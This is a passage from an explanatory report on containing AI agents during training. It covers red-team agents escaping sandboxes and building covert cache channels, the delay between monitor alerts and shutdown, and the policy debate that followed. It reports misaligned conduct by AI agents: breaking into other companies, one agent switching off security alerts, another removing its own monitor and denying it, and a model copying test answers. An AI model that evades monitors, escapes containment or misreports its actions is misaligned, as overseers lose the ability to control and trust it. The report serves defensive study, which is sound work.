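Even so, the training system is not fully sealed. Staff run experiments from elsewhere, so measurements and logs must come out and login checks must go through. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for this reason. Containment therefore depends on these services too, as it did on the drains at Pirbright.

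OpenAI tested the arrangement by having its own models attack it to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) describes teams of agents whose goals were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including a version of GPT-6 Astra that specialises in computer security and was not yet on sale.

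OpenAI gave the agents advantages that an escaping agent might not have, including the infrastructure's source code and notes on its possible weaknesses. Some tests began with an agent that already controlled its host machine and had got past the monitors, to see whether the outer layers could contain it on their own. OpenAI ran the tests on isolated copies of the research systems, because a successful attack on the real ones would be the kind of accident the tests were meant to prevent. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. Even 200 billion would be enough for 80,000 attempts of the length that SandboxEscapeBench originally allowed.

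OpenAI reported vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services that still had outside connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Each gave the agents some limited form of internet access. Agents also escaped from virtual machines by combining several flaws, some previously unknown.

Other agents, in separate virtual machines with no network or shared files, passed secrets to each other through the hardware they shared, using a covert channel of the kind Lampson had described. Security researchers had built similar channels between rented cloud computers by 2017, but now an AI agent could build one on request. In most of these tests, OpenAI had pointed the agents towards the channel or told them how to encode their messages, and most of the channels were slow.

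According to Huxiu, some readers complained that OpenAI had given the agents everything they needed, while others replied that a test should favour the attacker. Both points have some merit. An attacker's failure is stronger evidence that the container holds if the attacker had the source code. A flaw exploited after a hint is still real, but this doesn't show that an agent would have found it unaided, or wanted to.

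OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported them to the makers of the affected software. It also contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including Linux, so other developers' sandboxes benefit. But outside evaluators had not verified all of the fixes, according to Diario TI.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have detected, so the container passed the test only if the monitors count as part of it.

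### Monitors that have to stop a run

The monitoring system first runs small detectors on the model's internal activity for every token it produces. If they flag something worrying, it goes to reviewer models, which read the agent's reasoning and the commands it has given. Investigating agents can then go through the whole record and call in a person.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. If the activity is a probable breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm or pause the run. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after detection. A pause within that time would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, but it might be too late for a faster agent, or for one that needs only a minute to send out something that should have stayed inside the container.

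OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the first alert came about half an hour after the agents left their sandbox. The September incident was a better test because nobody knew in advance what the monitors needed to find. The alert arrived in less than 12 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later. The system should have ended the run automatically but did not, and according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, the model carried on for almost two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

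Detection had improved greatly since July, but the link between the alarm and the switch was still weak. That link is fairly simple to engineer, and a developer can test it every day by setting off false alarms.

Protecting the monitor from the agents it watches is harder. In early October, two OpenAI agents doing routine programming inside the company weakened their own supervision. One switched off alerts to the security team. The other removed its monitoring module and, when a user asked, denied having removed an active monitor. OpenAI says both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and took ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. Agents that write a company's software may cross the internal boundaries that Babcock and colleagues proposed while following a routine request, such as tidying up code.

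OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September recommend that developers keep records of agents' actions in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would deal with altered records like those METR's researchers found, but only if the records are correct when they are stored.

### What containment costs

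OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though the share varies a good deal between types of work. Inference is running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If 1,000 chips are producing an agent's output, about 200 more are needed to monitor it.

Containment also causes major delays. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, its largest planned training run was on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting to be moved to safer systems. The 11 days in September were in addition to these delays.

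Complete separation would be even more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping the data centres would practically require research teams to live inside them, in places such as Iowa. He also doubted the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

His first point is a persuasive argument against air-gapping everything. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI made a related complaint in September, after many people had told him to just unplug the models. He said that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many tools and resources, and that every change could reconnect something by mistake. He still thought the problem could be solved, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. As a compromise, OpenAI now keeps only the models offline and lets researchers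 work remotely.

A developer could also reserve the air gap for a small number of tests. A hacking evaluation with the safeguards turned off is short and unusually dangerous, which could justify sending a few people to Iowa for a week to run it.

Adler's second point depends on whose safety one counts. Outsiders bear much of the damage from an escape, so a precaution can be worthwhile for society as a whole even when it isn't for the developer. Rules that bind all developers exist partly for such cases.

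Anthropic had also cut internet access for all of its internal evaluations, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement of 23 October. Anthropic's break-ins had occurred during evaluations, so its restriction covers the setting where its containment failed. OpenAI's rule covers frontier training and most evaluations. It applies until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but the company has not said what safeguards would be sufficient. Without a stated standard, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI later relaxes the rule because its safeguards have improved or because a competitor has made progress.

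### What a failed escape attempt proves

Suppose a red team makes *n* independent attempts to escape, each with the same small chance *p* of success. The probability that all of them fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this equals 5%, *p* is about 3/n. A developer whose red team fails 80,000 times in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the chance per attempt is below 3/80,000, or about one in 27,000. But a training run may contain far more sessions than the test. In a million sessions, a chance just below that limit would produce about 37 escapes on average.

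The assumptions also overstate the container's security. Thousands of copies of one model tend to try the same things and overlook the same flaws, so they don't count as independent attackers. Tests with them also reveal little about whether the container would hold a later model that behaves differently. OpenAI says that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A container that held the earlier models may therefore never have faced a real attempt to escape.

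A developer can roughly estimate how many flaws a search has missed by having two red teams work separately and comparing what they find. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws, 10 of which both have found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 40. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 remain. If the two teams find nearly all the same flaws, few should be left. Publishing this estimate is more informative than stating that testing was extensive. However, the estimate covers only flaws that these teams could have found, and it will be too low if both teams run on the same model.

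The next model may well find flaws that neither team could. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI pointed one of its security models at Linux, whose kernel many sandboxes share or depend on. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 flaws that would each let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, even though people had been examining Linux for three decades. The run cost about $1.2 million in computing, or $1,279 for each flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Some of these flaws would probably be useless to an agent inside a sandbox, because escaping one is different from taking over a machine from an ordinary account. But anyone who called a Linux sandbox secure in September did so without knowing about these flaws.

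The search also makes Linux safer. By the end of ten days of scanning and analysis, 61 of the flaws had been fixed in the main version of Linux, and more fixes were on the way. Later models can't exploit a fixed flaw, however capable they are. If developers fix flaws faster than they introduce new ones, containers will get stronger.

A developer searches for weaknesses with the best model it has, but the container must hold the model it is about to train. OpenAI expects future models to find weaknesses that are unknown today. It now repeats the red-teaming continuously, and plans to use checkpoints (saved versions of a model that is still in training) as attackers. That would narrow the gap between the attacker and the contained model to days or weeks, but not close it. It also requires the contained model, or a closely related one, to report honestly on the holes in its own container. Nobody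 has reported a model holding back such a finding. A developer could check by planting a few flaws and counting how many the model reports.

### Proofs about a small container

Formal verification does not depend on which attackers have been tested, because a proof covers every possible input, including ones no current model would think of. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers published a proof in 2009 that its code meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem does not rule out such a proof, because seL4 is one particular program rather than an arbitrary one.

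The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. Linux has more than 40 million lines, so nobody is going to verify it at that rate, although AI models that write proofs may reduce the work. It is more practical to verify only the parts that must not fail, such as a small kernel that separates the virtual machines and the short program that forwards messages. Everything else, including Linux, could then stay on the inner side, where its faults would not break the containment.

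Even a perfect proof would leave several of the routes in this history open. The original proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and later proofs that seL4 stops information from leaking did not cover signals sent through timing, which OpenAI's agents used to communicate between virtual machines. Verified message forwarding would not have helped in July, when the flaws were in an approved server. In September the fault was in the settings, which a proof about the software does not cover unless the specification includes them.

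A proof is thus excellent evidence about one component and silent about whether that component was the one that mattered.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent can affect anything outside the offline world. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that staff have listed every outside connection, that the program guarding each one meets its specification, that the red team could not get past the outer firewall, and that an alarm ends the run within five minutes. Each claim needs its own evidence, so the proof about a kernel and the red team's failed attempts can each support part of the argument without having to support all of it.

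The most useful part of the case is probably its list of assumptions. If one assumption is that the model in training is no better at finding flaws than the models on the red team, the case stops being valid once the model in training becomes better. AISI's judgement about internet access did not specify when it would stop being valid. The hazards reports that the AEC required for planned reactors served a similar purpose to the case.

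OpenAI includes large-scale red-teaming in the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can go ahead. In its September guidelines, it called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can test wing metal until it breaks and rely on the next batch to be much the same.

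Safety cases also fail in industries with much more experience of them. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work as paperwork, and missed the danger that destroyed it. Someone who writes a safety case to get permission for a project wants it approved, so a person willing to refuse should review it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That is better than leaving them to the team that wants to start the run, but no outside regulator has the power to block it.

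By November OpenAI expected less of sandboxes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the Hugging Face incident showed why "we should not rely on sandboxing alone" for highly capable models. During training, when the company knows least about a model's aims, it depends mainly on the sandbox and the monitors. As employees and then customers start to use the model, the company relies less on the sandbox and more on alignment. It reviews the evidence before each stage and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back.

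This division of labour is sensible, and a company that sells agents probably could not avoid it. But it makes the move online a critical step, because much of the evidence that a model will behave well on the live internet comes from observing it offline. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently once it is online. OpenAI's September guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set a level at which that would block further progress.

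## Why containment has lagged behind capability work

Most of the measures OpenAI adopted after July 2026 were old. Engineers had used virtual machines, firewalls and separate logins for decades, but OpenAI, one of the world's richest AI developers, combined them properly only after its agents had broken into another company. A common explanation is that containment has lagged behind capability work. This usually means that few researchers have studied how to contain AI, that models improve faster than the defences around them, and that developers have little commercial reason to close the gap.

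### How much research there is

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys work on the boundary between an agent and the computer it runs on. Rashidi found 39 papers published since January 2023, five of them on designs for isolating an agent. Of those five, one is really about letting a person take over from the agent, and two are mainly about reducing the overhead of isolation. The other two propose new barriers: one separates the third-party apps that a model can call on, and the other controls a browser agent's web requests instead of its clicks.

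Rashidi's survey found 39 papers on containment, fewer than AI researchers post on an ordinary working day. The true number is higher, because Rashidi worked alone, searched for particular terms and left out general computer security. The survey also wasn't designed to measure how neglected containment research is.

The gaps it identifies are better evidence than the count. Researchers almost never compare isolation designs and permission systems on the same benchmark, so a developer can't tell which to choose. Studies of real lists of forbidden commands found that agents could get round between 69% and 98% of them, but no isolation paper has retested its defence against such attacks. Agents also take harmless actions nobody asked for in up to 17.1% of cases, and none of the papers on permissions deals with this.

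Every enforcement method in the survey depends on the person who writes the rules getting them right. This gap is directly relevant to the incidents of 2026, because Anthropic's break-ins began with a connection that somebody had left open and OpenAI's September incident began with a misconfigured service.

Commercial sandboxes are also poorly understood. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on six measures. For one part of this market, it found no published vulnerabilities, but also no continuous automated testing and no academic study, so flaws may have gone undetected.

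Staff numbers are available only for AI safety as a whole, and they are rough. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman estimated that leading laboratories had 300 or 400 safety researchers in 2022, while the world had 30,000 to 40,000 AI researchers. The safety researchers were equal to about 1% of the worldwide total, and presumably few of them worked on containment. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Jan Brauner, who complained that the AI world was pushing capabilities further "with safety and ethics as an afterthought".

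The group of James Mickens, a computer-security expert at Harvard, published a paper in 2025 on software and hardware that would make sandbox escapes harder. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, Mickens recalls that some people told him he was guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality". He doesn't say who they were or how many, so this is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the small number of papers on containment.

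Containment research will start several years late if the field waits for the first dangerous model, but the doubters had a reasonable case at the time. A weak model doesn't need a strong container, and a container is hard to test when no model can attack it. As Andronchik and Lokhmakov recount, a 2024 Google DeepMind study found no strong dangerous capabilities in its Gemini 1.0 models, and the forecasters it consulted expected models to cross the danger thresholds between 2025 and 2029.

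### Do models improve faster than defences?

The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, argues in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that it will probably take years to make computers secure enough for robust containment, and that AI capabilities are advancing much more rapidly. The group therefore expects many more escapes unless developers deliberately slow down. The article gives no figures for how fast security or capabilities are improving.

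There are figures for capability. In May 2026 AISI estimated that the length of software task a leading model can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months, or growing about sevenfold a year. On AISI's own hacking tasks, the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. In another AISI study, summarised by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, agents attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The best run completed 22 steps, and performance rose with the computing budget with no sign of levelling off.

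Security has no comparable trend line, because nobody measures the strength of a container in hours. The closest figure is how long it takes to install a repair. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of the core isolation software typically had a fix ready on about the day a flaw was announced. The sandbox products built on that software adopted new versions after anything from no delay to more than 471 days. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, 471 days is about 3.7 doublings, so

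2^3.7 ≈ 13

A sandbox that far out of date would face models able to complete tasks 13 times as long as the tasks models could handle when the fix came out. Task length is only a rough guide to skill at escaping, but a published flaw is much easier to exploit than an unknown one.

This suggests that installing fixes often takes longer than discovering them. A large AI developer runs its own computers and can update them the same day. It can also use its best model to look for flaws before anyone else finds them, as OpenAI did with Linux. A small hospital can't do any of this. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter of August 2026 that many other companies signed, says AI is helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up for years. It also warns that hospitals and water treatment plants are at risk and that the time to protect them is limited.

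The Center for AI Safety's argument is therefore more convincing about the computers an escaped agent would reach than about the container itself. If developers spent enough, they could keep their containers secure against increasingly capable models for some time. This becomes more important the longer the rest of the world takes to improve its security.

### Who pays for a container

A fusion company has to confine its plasma to have a product, but an AI developer can sell an agent without a good test container. Suppose, for illustration, that a better container costs the developer $10 million, mostly in delayed research, and would prevent escapes that cause $30 million of damage on average. If only $5 million of that damage falls on the developer, in repairs and lost business, the container isn't worth buying for the developer, even though it would leave society as a whole $20 million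 better off. Pollution creates the same problem, and the usual remedies are to make the polluter pay for the damage or to require a filter.

Competition makes delay worse for the developer, which may also lose customers. On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of automated AI research. They acknowledged that a company or country that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors, and asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing down together. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures a day later and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The same pressure discourages a developer from pausing to repair a sandbox, though the letter isn't about sandboxes. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its promise to pause.

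Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company after a similar testing mistake, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a sandbox's restrictions and copied test answers from a public website. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a security test, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. One careless team is a poor explanation for such similar problems at five developers in two countries. Weak incentives would explain the pattern, but shared tools and habits might too.

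Few rules counteract this. According to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, no US federal law specifically governs these models, and the Trump administration opposes binding regulation that could hinder innovation. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complains that the break-in at Hugging Face would unquestionably have been a crime if a person had done it. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California has transparency rules, which SpaceXAI is challenging in court. But neither sets a minimum strength for a test container, whereas a reactor's builders had to show regulators how its containment would perform in an accident.

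The incentives did change after July, when OpenAI's share of the damage rose sharply because it had to pause training, explain itself to the public and rebuild much of its research network. In the example, the developer would buy the container once its own share of the damage exceeded $10 million, and a public scandal can push it past that amount. But a scandal can only happen if somebody finds out about the incident, and Mickens points out that the public has no way of knowing whether such incidents have happened a hundred times this year. A developer that expects to find something embarrassing also has a reason not to look.

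### Fifty years of isolation research

The main objection to this argument is that computer scientists have worked on containment since at least 1973, when Lampson described the confinement problem. That work produced virtual machines, verified kernels and the study of covert channels. A survey limited to AI agents leaves out almost all of it, even though a virtual machine works the same way whether or not the program inside it is a language model.

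Security specialists have also begun to treat agents as an ordinary target. Rashidi describes Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for AI coding agents. To win a prize, contestants had to cross a real security boundary while someone was using the agent normally; getting a model to say something forbidden was not enough. They found flaws in all three agents in the category, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor. One flaw in OpenAI's agent won $40,000. Defences are improving as well. In its designers' own tests, a strict permission system reduced the success rate of attacks from 74.6% to zero, though the designers assumed that no attacker had compromised the system itself.

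The objection is right about knowledge. Anthropic's incidents in particular could have been prevented without new research. Practice lagged there, and more papers would not have helped much.

It is less convincing about agents that look for ways to escape. Security engineers usually give untrusted code as few permissions as possible, but customers want an agent to read their files, install programs and use the web. A study of 290 reports of misuse, cited by Rashidi, found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and approving its actions one by one. The older research offers no convenient option between these two, and most of the gaps Rashidi's survey finds are in this area.

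### Why many researchers chose alignment

Another defence of the neglect is that it was deliberate. Many of the people most worried about powerful AI thought containment was the wrong problem, because it leaves a system's aims unchanged, may give the system's owners false confidence, and would probably fail against a system much more capable than they are. Bostrom saw containment as temporary, as did Babcock and his colleagues. If they were right, the shortage of containment papers partly reflects good judgement.

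The argument is strong for superintelligence but weak for the agents of 2026, which needed flaws and open connections to escape. Containment that works for only a few more generations of models would still protect outsiders during that time, and alignment researchers need somewhere to study a model before they know whether they can trust it. Alignment can give false confidence too, because a model may behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Mickens thinks the 2026 incidents show that even the leading companies can't guarantee alignment in all circumstances. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that aligning AI with human values would not by itself keep people in charge.

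So the argument supports spending more on alignment than on containers, but it doesn't justify how little attention containers seem to have received.

Developers can also reply that the neglect is over. Since July 2026, OpenAI especially has devoted a lot of computing to its monitors and accepted delays to its research for the sake of containment. These efforts are serious, but they came after the break-ins and mostly from companies whose failures were already public, which fits the explanation about incentives fairly well. It will be more reassuring if they continue through a year without incidents.

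### Suleyman's wider containment

*The Coming Wave*, which Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar, treats the container around a model as only a small part of the problem. The book defines containment as the ability to control a technology, limit it and, if necessary, shut it down at any stage, from the laboratory to worldwide use.

He finds little encouragement in history, because useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and rulers who banned them mostly only delayed them. His main partial exception is nuclear weapons, which are expensive, hard to make and frightening enough that governments agreed on treaties. He expects AI and synthetic biology to be harder to contain because they improve quickly, have uses almost everywhere, let small groups do great damage and may act on their own. National rivalry, profit, open publication and researchers' ambition drive their development.

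No single measure could withstand all that, so Suleyman proposes layers. The technical ones include secure sandboxes, dependable off-switches and far more safety research, and he wants leading companies to spend at least a fifth of their research budgets on safety. The institutional ones include outside audits, companies with duties beyond profit, and a culture in which people report their own mistakes, as pilots do. Governments would add licences, treaties and controls on the supply of advanced chips, mainly to gain time. The layers depend on each other. A treaty that limits dangerous training runs would achieve little without inspectors, who need technical tests that work.

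The 2026 incidents support his point about institutions. In June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alarm, which a rule requiring them to stop the run after any such alarm might have prevented.

Suleyman's idea of containment is so broad, covering everything from firewalls to treaties, that it is hard to tell whether it has succeeded or which part to fund first. He also accepts that very strict control could require oppressive surveillance, so he wants a narrow path between catastrophe and a police state. He concludes that containment must be possible because the alternatives are so bad, which is a good reason to try but not evidence that such a path exists.

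### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, a group of scientists published an open letter on containing "cyber-capable" models, which can find and exploit flaws in software. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, and InfoCom counted 499 by 19 October. The signatories include Stuart Russell, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI. Russell's comparison with fusion was about alignment, but the signatories ask for both alignment research and stronger containers.

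It makes three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should adopt high-assurance containment at once and "initially default to air gapping".
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise ways of containing and aligning models that need more access, such as an internet connection.
- Developers must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

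The air gap is a starting point, to be relaxed as standards develop, much as Asilomar began with the strictest protection. It would have stopped the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies that Claude attacked. It would also be expensive, for the reasons OpenAI's staff gave when people told them to unplug their models, and it is hard to see how it could apply to agents that customers use online. According to InfoCom, the letter allows some models to stay connected and says that developers should decide what such a model may do based on how hard its behaviour is to predict. It is also unclear how many models count as cyber-capable. A model that programs well is also fairly good at finding flaws, so in a year or two the category may cover almost every model worth selling.

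The public record is probably the most valuable and the cheapest of the three proposals. It would reduce the advantage developers gain by not looking for incidents, at least if they faced a penalty for failing to report. It should also include the number of tests, which the usual counts of laboratory accidents leave out. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found unauthorised actions in one in 12. But only AISI had meant its agents to be online, so the difference is weak evidence of whose models behave better. A list of incidents without such details would mostly favour developers that run few tests or search their records badly.

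CNA notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. His view partly matches the letter's, which also blames poor security practice and says that safer test environments could have prevented the breaches. Someone who accepts LeCun's explanation could still support all three recommendations, since standards and accident records are meant to address engineering failures.

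### What governments have done

The scientists said voluntary commitments, which are most of what governments have offered, were not enough. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety that has no formal means of enforcement. Four days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Two days before it, the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving AISI early access to their models. That access could help AISI find dangerous behaviour before release, but it does not govern how developers contain their own tests.

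Two bills in Congress would go further. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Center for AI Safety. Covering internal use matters because most of the 2026 incidents happened before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems. The failed automatic shutdown in OpenAI's September incident suggests that this requirement would address a real problem.

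Some industry leaders want more than the accord too. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said the AI field still had a lot of work to do to adopt the practices that biology and the nuclear sector use to secure critical systems. He expects some kind of international standards body will eventually be necessary, but wants its certification to adapt quickly as the technology changes. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said new safety laws were urgently needed and that the industry should get over its "allergy" to regulation.

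In November France led a declaration that commits its signatories to share more information and build early-warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Japan, Norway and the Netherlands endorsed it, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. This resembles the record the scientists asked for, except that nobody has to take part. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had nothing against the text but predicted that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

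Canada has also proposed a global technology stability board, modelled on the body that monitors the world's financial system. On 3 December its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board was urgently needed but did not say whether anyone had agreed to create it, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The same day he announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to research cyber defence, including the security of AI agents. A few weeks earlier the government had announced it would invest 800 times as much, $1.6 billion, in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models, though the two sums aren't strictly comparable because the government may get its investment back.
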